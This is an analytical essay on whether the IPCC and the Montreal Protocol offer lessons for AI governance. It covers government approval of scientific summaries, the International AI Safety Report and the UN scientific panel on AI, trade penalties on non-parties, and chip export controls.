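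Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected officers choose among them, aiming for a range of scientific views and regions and a mix of new and returning authors. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review for at least six weeks and normally eight. Experts and governments then review a second draft and a draft summary for policymakers for at least eight weeks. Governments comment on the summary once more before they meet to approve it. The three rounds take at least 6 + 8 + 8 = 22 weeks, or about five months, not counting time for rewriting. Authors address every comment, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

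The last stage is unusual because government delegates meet the authors for about a week and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. Governments only "accept" the full report, which means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced but do not debate its sentences, according to another IPCC fact sheet (2024).

De Pryck describes what happens when a delegation objects to a sentence in an IPCC report. The authors first defend the sentence or suggest other wording. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they meet with the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many are, the chair sets up a separate group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which can meet for days. If that also fails, the governments either record the disagreement or delete the sentence. In practice, they cannot rewrite it against the authors'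 will, because the IPCC would face severe criticism. In 2014, when delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached an agreement the next day.

### What approval buys

A delegate who has agreed to a sentence in front of everyone cannot easily dispute it at the next climate summit. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, relied on this in 2009 when he told world leaders that their own governments had "full ownership" of the latest report. *Politics of approval* describes how sentences from the summaries later appear in ministers' speeches, news coverage and the reports of governments and campaign groups.

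The history of the carbon budget shows how governments can take ownership of a scientific finding. A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can ever emit if warming is to stay below a given level. It follows from the nearly straight-line relationship between total emissions and temperature, and it raises the awkward question of who may use what is left. *Changing climate change* recounts how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the idea at the approval session of September 2013, partly because it focused only on carbon dioxide and not on other greenhouse gases. The IPCC authors had expected opposition from review comments and rumours, and had prepared the evidence for their text accordingly. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved, but the governments that had opposed it did agree to it.

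Approving an IPCC report gives governments only limited ownership of its findings. In October 2018 governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate summit that December, as Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* reported, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped the other countries from "welcoming" the report. Aberystwyth University (2024) attributes this to a worry that approval would look like official support for the 1.5°C goal. If so, the four countries thought approval carried some weight, but not enough to keep them from blocking the welcome.

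### What approval costs

Some findings are left out of the summary because governments object to them. De Pryck gives two examples from the 2014 report on cutting emissions: a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both mattered to the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement, and several governments opposed including them. Frustrated authors suggested that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. Authors may also leave out material they expect a government to reject, and outsiders will rarely know.

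Governments do not all have the same influence on the text. Bayer (2024), in *Government participation in virtual negotiations*, counted 134 countries at the approval sessions for the fifth round of reports and 147 for the sixth, when the pandemic moved many sessions online. But a country can attend a session and still miss the key bargaining. According to Millan and Roston, in *How China, US, Norway Played Down a Critical UN Climate Document*, China, the US, Norway and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that significantly altered the 2023 summary, and no delegate from Africa or South America was in the room for the bargaining.

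*Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings* (Hermansen, 2026) used language-processing software to measure how much governments engaged with two topics in the sixth assessment round, carbon management (such as capturing and storing carbon dioxide) and nature-based solutions (such as restoring forests). Engagement varied by topic, which qualifies the usual view that a few large delegations dominate everything. Two topics are a small sample, but the result is consistent with delegations saving their effort for the findings that affect them most. If so, an AI panel with line-by-line approval should expect trouble from different governments on different subjects, and probably the most from those with large AI industries when the subject is the risk from frontier models.

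#### Six failures to agree on a date

The most serious drawback at present is delay. The IPCC's seventh assessment round began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when to publish its three main reports. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, they failed to agree for the sixth time in a row. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks and called them a "profound disappointment".

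The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to end at a summit in late 2028. Many governments want all three reports out by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for a later date. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that were left on the table in Addis Ababa:

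| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest option delivers only the physical science report in time. The governments are fighting over whether ministers will have the other two reports when they decide what to do a few months later.

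Those who want more time argue that the faster schedule leaves authors less than three years and makes it hard for developing countries to review the drafts. The difficulty is real. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reported that a 2025 session in Hangzhou ran more than 30 hours over. Many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions. Yet the research group Climate Analytics (2025) found that the vast majority of governments, in both rich and developing countries, publicly supported the faster plan at that session. Some of the opponents export oil and gas and have an obvious interest in a stocktake with less science in it. Because the IPCC works by consensus, a few countries can hold up the rest whatever their motive.

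The dispute has spread to the budget, because a budget for next year's meetings implies a timetable. Without an agreed budget, the IPCC's staff may not spend even the money they have. Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part. Governments will discuss the timeline again in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Varadhan warns in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (2026) that countries may have to plan the next phase of climate action without agreed science on questions such as how far warming can be reversed.

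### Did the reports change policy?

IPCC reports have informed policy. Keating's *Q&A* (2026) on the standoff notes that the 2013 and 2014 reports have been credited with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. But that goal was not itself a policy, and global emissions kept rising.

The reports had clearer effects inside countries where some institution could act on them. After the 2018 report on 1.5°C, the British government asked its official climate advisers to review the national target of an 80% cut in emissions. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that law in 2019. In the Netherlands, a campaign group called Urgenda sued the state for doing too little. A 2007 IPCC report had indicated that developed countries needed to cut their emissions by 25–40% between 1990 and 2020 for a good chance of limiting warming to 2°C. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld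 an order to cut emissions by at least 25%. It relied on the IPCC's range partly because governments had repeatedly acknowledged it in climate talks.

In the Dutch case, government ownership of the IPCC's findings had the effect its defenders hope for, but a court had to enforce it. Britain already had a climate law and a body of advisers to whom the government must respond. Governments without such institutions could approve an IPCC summary and carry on as before.

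### The two AI panels

The idea of an IPCC for AI predates ChatGPT. Canada and France proposed one in 2018. It became the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that produced research reports but never acquired authority comparable to the IPCC's. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, renewed the proposal in the *Financial Times*. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI could do and how fast it was developing, and needed an independent expert body to inform them.

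A few weeks later, at the Bletchley summit, 28 countries agreed to commission a report on the state of the science (Klein and Patrick 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*). This became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff, and about a hundred experts contribute. They assess what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can reduce them, but do not recommend policies. Some 30 countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, have named representatives to comment on drafts, but the experts decide the final content.

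The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before an AI summit. A yearly report proved too slow. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had to add a note about it. Since October 2025 the team has also published short "key updates" between the full reports. The first covered new capabilities and reported that several developers had strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards.

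The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit and a more formal basis. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Each year the panel must present a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups, for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

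| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in choosing experts | Nominate authors, elect the officers who choose | Name an advisory panel, but not the writers | Appoint members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Comment on drafts | None |
| Schedule | Every five to eight years | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly |
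| Main audience | UN climate talks | AI summits | Global Dialogue |

Both AI bodies kept the IPCC's practice of assessing existing research, its reluctance to prescribe policy and its link to a recurring meeting, but dropped line-by-line approval. The obvious reason is speed. The UN panel had only about five months between its appointment and the first Dialogue, and 22 weeks of comment periods would have taken up nearly all of that time.

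The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second. Under IPCC rules, that refusal could have blocked the summary, whereas Bengio's team published without American support. The drawback is that the country with the most advanced AI companies is not committed to the findings.

### The dispute over an IPCC for AI

Klein and Patrick complain that people who list models for AI governance, such as the IPCC, have seldom examined whether those models fit. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) suggests asking what jobs AI governance needs done, rather than which institution it should resemble, and includes building scientific consensus among those jobs. Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in how it is governed, but the suggestion is sensible. The case for building scientific consensus is that governments are unlikely to agree on how to govern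 AI if they cannot agree on what it can do.

Critics reply that AI moves too fast for this kind of assessment. The IPCC's current round began four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and its synthesis report is due in 2029. An AI report on that schedule would be useless, but this is an objection only to the schedule. The International AI Safety Report's key updates are a fair answer to it, though a short update cannot get as much outside review as a report that takes years.

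A harder problem for AI panels is that companies hold much of the evidence. IPCC authors work mainly from published research, and scientists anywhere can measure the temperature of the sea, but only a developer and the people it gives access to can test an unreleased model. A panel can't assess results it never sees, however it chooses its authors or approves its summaries, so governments would need disclosure rules to fix this.

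The lack of settled science worries even some supporters of a scientific panel on AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposed an expert commission on frontier AI but noted that it would have little research on the risks to assess, and might have to encourage more through workshops and research agendas. The IPCC also started before the science was certain. Its first report, in 1990, predicted that scientists would need a decade or more to detect the strengthened greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. But climate scientists were working from agreed physics, and AI researchers have no equivalent.

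AI panels can borrow the IPCC's way of describing uncertainty, which uses two scales. One expresses probability, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The other expresses confidence, from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Scientists can responsibly use the first scale for a rise in sea level, but nobody can do so for the loss of control of an AI system. Experts can still use the second scale to tell a minister, for instance, that the evidence on one risk is strong while the evidence on another is thin and disputed.

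Jessica Melugin is right that politics shapes IPCC summaries. She objects that it makes them alarmist, but in most of De Pryck's examples governments removed or softened what scientists wrote.

### Which design choices the IPCC informs

The general advice to assemble experts and summarise the evidence does poorly on the six-question test. It is good advice, but it is not specific to climate governance. Medicine follows it in systematic reviews of treatments, and the ozone treaties have their own scientific panels. AI also already has two bodies doing this work.

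The IPCC's experience is much more informative about government approval, because few other institutions give governments such control over a scientific text. Approval gave the findings an authority that a court could rely on, but it depended on a subject that changes slowly and governments willing to let the process finish. AI changes quickly, and the American votes and refusals suggest that the willingness is missing too. Diplomats who want governments to endorse the UN panel's findings should therefore not make the yearly report subject to government approval. They could instead ask governments to approve a short, separate statement every few years on findings that have held up, so that a deadlock would delay only the statement.

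The failure in Addis Ababa supports a more specific lesson, that anyone who might gain from delay should not control the schedule or the funding. The UN panel's founding resolution requires a yearly report, and the General Assembly should resist proposals to negotiate the date each time. The International AI Safety Report depends on Britain for its staff, so it could end if the British government changed its mind. Other governments that value the report could promise money several years ahead.

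Dropping the plenary sessions also removes the only place where every country can question the authors. The UN has 193 members and the panel has 40, so at least 153 countries have no national on it. Governments may find it easier to ignore a report they did not help produce. The British and Dutch cases suggest a remedy that does not depend on consensus: a national parliament could require its AI regulator to respond publicly to each assessment and explain any decision not to act.

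## Penalties for staying out: the Montreal Protocol and proposals for an AI treaty

Schwab advises treaty drafters to penalize countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did. The protocol is a good case to draw lessons from because it worked. Every country had joined by 2009, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century. People disagree more about why it worked, and Schwab has given two different explanations.

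### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and by the 1980s companies used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability let CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by the late 1990s, and to freeze their production and consumption of three halons, chemicals used mainly to put out fires.

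The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how governments measured consumption. They added a country's production and imports, subtracted its exports, and weighted each chemical by the damage it does relative to CFC-11. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, imports 30 and exports 20 consumes 110 weighted tonnes. If it switched entirely to an HCFC, a less damaging substitute with a weight of 0.11 or less, the figure would fall to about 12 at most. Each limit applied to a whole group of chemicals, so countries could start with those easiest to replace.

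The protocol also contained non-party trade measures, which restrict trade in specified goods with countries that have not joined. Parties stopped buying CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also agreed not to import listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-parties. A non-party that could show it was keeping to the protocol's limits was exempt from the bans.

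Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund to pay these countries' extra costs of switching. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

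The protocol's most unusual feature is its revision procedure. Two-thirds of the parties can vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical already covered, and six months after formal notice the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds it astonishing that so few people have written about this. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, but a country that does not ratify counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. By 1992 the parties had replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 1996.

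Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and halons fell by 88% in the European Union, 85% in Japan and nearly 100% in the United States. It almost doubled in China and almost tripled in India, which the Protocol allowed because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

### Precaution and measurement

*Governing the unprecedented* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to precaution "under profound uncertainty". When a reader later asked for practical lessons, Schwab said instead that the protocol worked because scientists had given policymakers specific, measurable indicators. Both explanations could be partly right, but the first implies that governments should act before they have good measurements, and the second that they should get the measurements first.

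The precautionary account is partly right. As DeSombre points out, Montreal was the first global environmental treaty on a problem that was still theoretical. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had proved that CFCs caused it when governments signed the protocol in September 1987. But *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol* describes governments as reluctant until the discovery of the hole gave them a sense of urgency.

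The limits countries first agreed under that uncertainty were also too weak. Dutch and American researchers, whose work the OECD summarises, estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without any controls and double under the original protocol. Under the limits agreed in 1992, rates would peak at about 10% above normal around 2060. Precaution produced a modest first step and a way to strengthen it, but most of the protection came later, when the evidence was better and the replacements were cheaper. This suggests that drafters of an AI treaty could set mild limits early and let a qualified majority tighten them without a new round of ratification.

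The measurements were useful, but governments measured tonnes of chemicals leaving factories, and the protocol's limits did not depend on how thin the ozone layer had become. Factories were easy to monitor because there were few producers, only 15 by one count the Stimson Center cites. Good measurements alone cannot explain the success, because the Kyoto Protocol also counted tonnes of gas, weighted by their warming effect, and achieved far less. The closest counterpart in AI to a tonne of CFCs is a chip or a quantity of compute, whereas Schwab's proposed benchmarks test for the danger itself.

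### Substitutes and the companies that made them

DeSombre shows that replacements for CFCs did not yet exist when the Montreal Protocol was negotiated, although many people assume that they did and that this made the agreement easy. DuPont, the largest American producer, stopped looking for new substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when international limits had become likely. That year an industry group said that fully satisfactory replacements would not be available in the foreseeable future. By 1988 DuPont and AT&T had announced competitively priced replacements for electronics, food packaging and other uses.

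Regulation created the market for CFC substitutes. Many cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, so nobody would have developed them without customers who had to switch. The United States also taxed ozone-depleting chemicals, at a rate that rose from $1.37 per weighted pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, which helped triple the price of many of these chemicals. Some companies found they needed no substitute. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year.

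American producers came to support a treaty partly for selfish reasons. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, and stricter domestic rules looked inevitable, so producers wanted their foreign competitors to face limits too. They also hoped to sell the replacements abroad. CFCs were also a small part of a company like DuPont's business. American sales came to a little over $500 million a year, although $128 billion worth of installed equipment relied on the chemicals.

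In an exchange on Tom Dlal's Effective Altruism Forum page, one participant called ozone an exceptionally easy problem and a misleading guide to AI, because a few plants made the chemicals and replacing them was simple. Another replied that AI is heavily concentrated too. The reply is fair about concentration, and DeSombre's history makes the replacement look less simple than the critic supposed. But refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold, whereas the capability that AI buyers want is often what makes a model dangerous. For example, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

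Domestic rules on CFCs led the industry to lobby for rules that would bind everyone else. Schwab does not mention this lesson, but it is relevant to AI because American lawmakers often hear that strict domestic rules would hand the AI industry to China. Legislators could reasonably pass a national law without waiting for a treaty, in the hope that AI companies would then ask for one. But the companies might prefer to spend their money on getting the law repealed, so this works only if repeal looks hopeless to them, as it did to the CFC producers.

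### South Korea, India and China

Trade rules did bring in some reluctant countries, and South Korea is the best example. It made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself before long. It also expected to spend much more on adapting than the Multilateral Fund would pay. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the protocol raised the prospect of restrictions on goods made with CFCs as well as goods containing them. South Korea joined in 1992.

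A year later the parties decided that they could not enforce a ban on goods made with CFCs, because a solvent used to clean a circuit board leaves no trace for customs officers to find. The most frightening penalty for electronics exporters was therefore never imposed, but the threat of it had probably already put some pressure on countries to join.

The trade rules alone did not persuade every country to join. Very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, although the treaty had included the rules from the start. India and China said they would join only if they received adequate financial help, and membership rose quickly once the Fund existed. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the money and the penalties, but it suggests that the Fund brought in the two largest countries outside the treaty and the trade rules then made it sensible for almost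 all the others to join.

### A participation game

A game with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose each of ten countries can pay 5 to cut its emissions, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains a net 10 − 5 = 5. But a country gets back only 1 of the 5 it pays for its own cut, so each is tempted to free ride.

Under a treaty with a trade penalty, every party and non-party loses 1 for each country on the other side. If *k* other countries are already in, a country that joins gets *k* + 1 from the cuts, pays 5 and loses 9 − *k* in trade, for a total of 2*k* − 13. A country that stays out gets *k* from the others' cuts and loses *k* in trade, for a total of 0.

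| Other countries already in | Stay out | Join at a cost of 5 | Join at a cost of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −13 | −20 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | −8 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | −2 |

At a cost of 5, a country gains by joining once at least seven others have joined. A group of eight is therefore stable, because each member gets 1 and would get 0 by leaving. The ninth country then gets 3 by joining and the tenth gets 5, so the rest join too. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes this change, in which cutting emissions is still a prisoner's dilemma but joining becomes a coordination game, where each country wants to do what most of the others do.

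The difficulty is getting to eight, because the first country to join loses 13. Montreal's drafters addressed this by having the protocol take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to go first alone. Money also helps. If a fund paid 4 of the 5, a country would gain by joining when only five others had joined.

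But Barrett argues that these payments shifted the difficulty at Montreal to making rich countries pay. *Who will win the ozone game?*, which also uses game theory, argues that developing countries could have bargained for more and that their ten-year grace period made the agreement less stable.

A race for AI advantage would raise the private cost of restraint. If that cost rises from 5 to 12, no country gains by joining, however many others have joined. But a treaty wouldn't be worth having in that case, because restraint by all ten countries is worth only 10 to each, less than the cost of 12. Suppose the danger is also greater, so that each country's restraint is worth 2 to every country. Universal membership would then give each country 20 − 12 = 8. A country facing nine members would get 18 from their restraint, minus a penalty of 9, by staying out. Since 9 is more than 8, the treaty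 would fall apart even though every country would gain from it.

A stronger penalty could save the treaty. If each country loses 2 in trade for every country on the other side, the lone outsider gets 18 − 18 = 0, and joining is the better choice once eight others are in. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temptation to stay out. The game also assumes that members will carry out a trade ban that hurts them, and that all countries are the same size. Neither is true when the outsider is the United States or China. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thinks a climate treaty must enforce both joining and compliance, but warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

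### What studies of enforcement have found

In *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) studied 265 regional trade agreements signed after the Montreal Protocol. They compared countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals in the three years before and after signing. After an ordinary trade agreement, countries used more CFCs relative to their limits, although most stayed within them. Where the agreement had a clause on ozone or the protocol, the increase disappeared or reversed.

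Countries with more of these ozone clauses also ratified the Montreal Protocol's later amendments sooner. For the 1990 amendment, each trade agreement was associated with a 36–45% higher chance of ratifying in a given year, and each ozone clause with a further 22–30%. This is weaker evidence than the result on CFC use, because governments that sign many trade agreements may ratify all kinds of treaties sooner.

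The most interesting finding for Schwab's proposal is that legally enforceable clauses did no better than the others at limiting CFC use. Lundberg and colleagues think this is because most countries were already well within their limits, so there was little to punish. The protocol's members had also been lenient with each other. As of 2022, they had never suspended anyone, and when Russia fell behind in the 1990s, they recommended financial help for it. A drafter who copied only the penalties for outsiders would leave out a large part of the design, which is the lenient treatment of members in difficulty.

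A much broader review is more favourable to enforcement. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, collected 224 studies of treaties in many fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, and most others did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature that drafters control that showed potential to improve the rest. The finding supports Schwab, but governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

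Penalties for outsiders also fail sometimes. The Basel Convention bans trade in hazardous waste with non-parties, and the United States has never ratified it. According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), Basel allows members to make separate agreements with non-parties if the environmental standards are equivalent. The United States trades waste with other rich countries under such an agreement, so it has little need to join. The convention on endangered species accepted comparable paperwork from non-parties, and wildlife traders used those countries to make illegal goods look legal until members demanded details of who had issued the papers.

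### Climate clubs and border charges

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade penalties against non-members in climate policy, as the Montreal Protocol had done. Members of a "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, no large group of countries stayed together without a penalty, but a tariff of a few per cent could keep many of them in the club at a modest carbon price. The club was hard to sustain at a much higher carbon price, as in the game when the cost of joining rises.

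No government has created a club like this. The closest existing policy is the European Union's carbon border charge, which has applied in full since January 2026 to imports such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers must pay roughly what a European producer would have paid for the emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A country can therefore reduce the charge on its exports by adopting its own carbon price, and keep the revenue. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market.

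The charge depends on how a product was made rather than what it contains, which is the kind of trade measure Montreal's parties gave up on in 1993. Steel from a clean furnace looks the same as steel from a dirty one, so the EU relies on emissions reports from foreign factories. The charge has also been hard to defend politically. Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization, and in August 2025 the EU promised the United States to look for more flexibility in applying it. If a bloc as large as the EU softens a charge on a few materials under American pressure, it would struggle to impose a far more painful penalty over AI.

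### Would penalties have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement?

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. It gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The agreement required only a year's notice and imposed no penalty for leaving.

Schwab is therefore right that leaving Paris carried no penalty, but it is less clear that this is why the agreement has disappointed people. No other country left in the year between the United States giving notice and departing, and members can stay in while pledging very little. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett sees the main weakness as a lack of assurance that others will contribute. A penalty for leaving would not provide that assurance.

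Trade penalties in the Paris Agreement would probably also have kept the United States from joining. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries and not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Perlo describes how angry American politicians were that Kyoto exempted China, because they thought the exemption would put their own economy at a disadvantage. The Paris negotiators designed the agreement with the Senate's opposition in mind. At the last moment they changed a "shall" to a "should" in the passage on rich countries' targets, so that President Obama could accept the agreement without a Senate vote he would have lost. A version with trade penalties would almost certainly have needed that vote.

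A penalty that falls only on countries that leave a treaty gives a cautious government a reason never to join. Montreal's trade rules fell on every country outside the treaty, whether it had left or had never joined. Leaving Montreal is easy on paper, since a party can give a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but a country that leaves loses access to the controlled goods. Schwab recommends "exit costs", whereas Montreal is evidence for penalizing all outsiders.

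The Senate sometimes accepts such rules. In 2022 it voted 69–27 to ratify the Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. Members will restrict trade in these gases with non-parties from 2033. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* notes that Kigali has made the non-party rules relevant again. American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they had replacements to sell and feared losing markets if the United States stayed out. So the United States can join a treaty that penalizes non-members, but in this case ratification depended on an industry that expected to profit.

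### Market access, liability and chips

People have already proposed similar penalties for AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests an international organisation that would certify countries that regulate AI properly. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members, and prevent countries that refuse to regulate from undercutting them.

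Restricting market access is the closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's penalties. A treaty could bar a frontier AI developer from selling in member countries unless its own government had joined or enforced equivalent rules. De Anzizu thinks world trade rules allow measures against non-members if they match what members require of each other. Authorities could check fairly easily whether a company sells a model in their country, but tracing AI through a supply chain would be much harder. A customs officer would struggle to tell whether a washing machine was designed with the help of an uncertified model, just as with a circuit board that may have been cleaned with CFCs.

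A ban on sales also does not address the danger from models that are not for sale. CFC producers had to sell their product to make money from it, but an AI company can use its most capable model internally for months before release, and an army may never release its models. The ban would have little effect between the United States and China, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China and so have no sales there to lose.

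Oil-spill law offers a better precedent for liability than climate policy does. Under the international convention on oil spills, member countries require any large tanker that enters their ports to carry insurance, whatever flag it flies. An AI treaty could similarly require foreign developers to carry insurance before they sell to members' citizens. That would work for harms that courts can trace and insurers can afford, such as injuries caused by a faulty medical AI system. It would help much less with a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover, or with a foreign government that ignores the court.

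#### Restricting the supply of advanced chips

Chips look most like CFCs because they are physical, countable and come from a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML produces the machines that print the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres and perhaps estimate how much training they have done, but could not tell from the count alone what the resulting model can do.

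Smugglers would still get some chips to countries outside the treaty. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The Montreal Protocol survived a large black market in CFCs, perhaps 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s. DeSombre expected that market to fade as the old air conditioners that needed CFCs wore out. Chips wear out too, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so smuggled chips might become more dangerous before they wear out.

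Scientists could also detect cheating on the Montreal Protocol by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018, years after the worldwide ban on CFC-11, they reported unexpected emissions of it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China, and the Chinese government took some action. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. Investigators might notice its electricity use or heat, but they could not easily use these to tell it apart from ordinary computing.

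South Korea's experience also casts doubt on withholding chips as a penalty. The threat to its exports worried it, but a cut in CFC supply would not have worried it much for long, because it was well on the way to making its own. China is likewise building its own chip industry, and restrictions give it more reason to hurry. The United States has also limited chip exports to China since 2022, and it cannot use chips it already withholds as a threat, although it agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. For China, chips might work better as a reward for joining, with supply restored in return for inspections.

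#### Who could penalise the United States or China?

The largest consumers of CFCs wrote the Montreal Protocol's penalties, and most of the countries affected were smaller. An AI treaty would first have to restrain the two strongest powers, the United States and China. The United States and its allies can do real harm to China by restricting chips, and China can harm the United States by restricting rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China's threat in October 2025 to restrict them helped produce a trade truce within weeks. But each country has used this leverage for its own advantage, and neither has offered to hand it over to an impartial treaty body.

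Other countries have less power over either, because the penalties they could impose would hurt them too badly to be credible threats. The EU could close its market to American models, but European businesses rely on them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American chip supplies, but neither is likely to do so to a country it depends on for defence.

Nuclear policy already offers most of this advice, and someone designing chip controls would learn more from it than from CFCs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricts supplies of nuclear material to non-nuclear states unless they accept inspections, and since 1992 the main suppliers have generally required inspections of a buyer's entire nuclear programme. Nuclear history also supports the warning about powerful outsiders. India never joined the treaty and tested bombs in 1974 and 1998, yet in 2008 the suppliers exempted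 it from their rule at American urging. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and has endured severe sanctions without giving up its weapons.

The Montreal Protocol is a better model than the nuclear regime in other respects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the Montreal Protocol put the earliest and strictest limits on the rich countries, which accepted them. Its trade rules also exempted non-members that met its standards. An AI treaty with these features would be easier to defend to a country that suspects the leading AI countries of protecting their lead.

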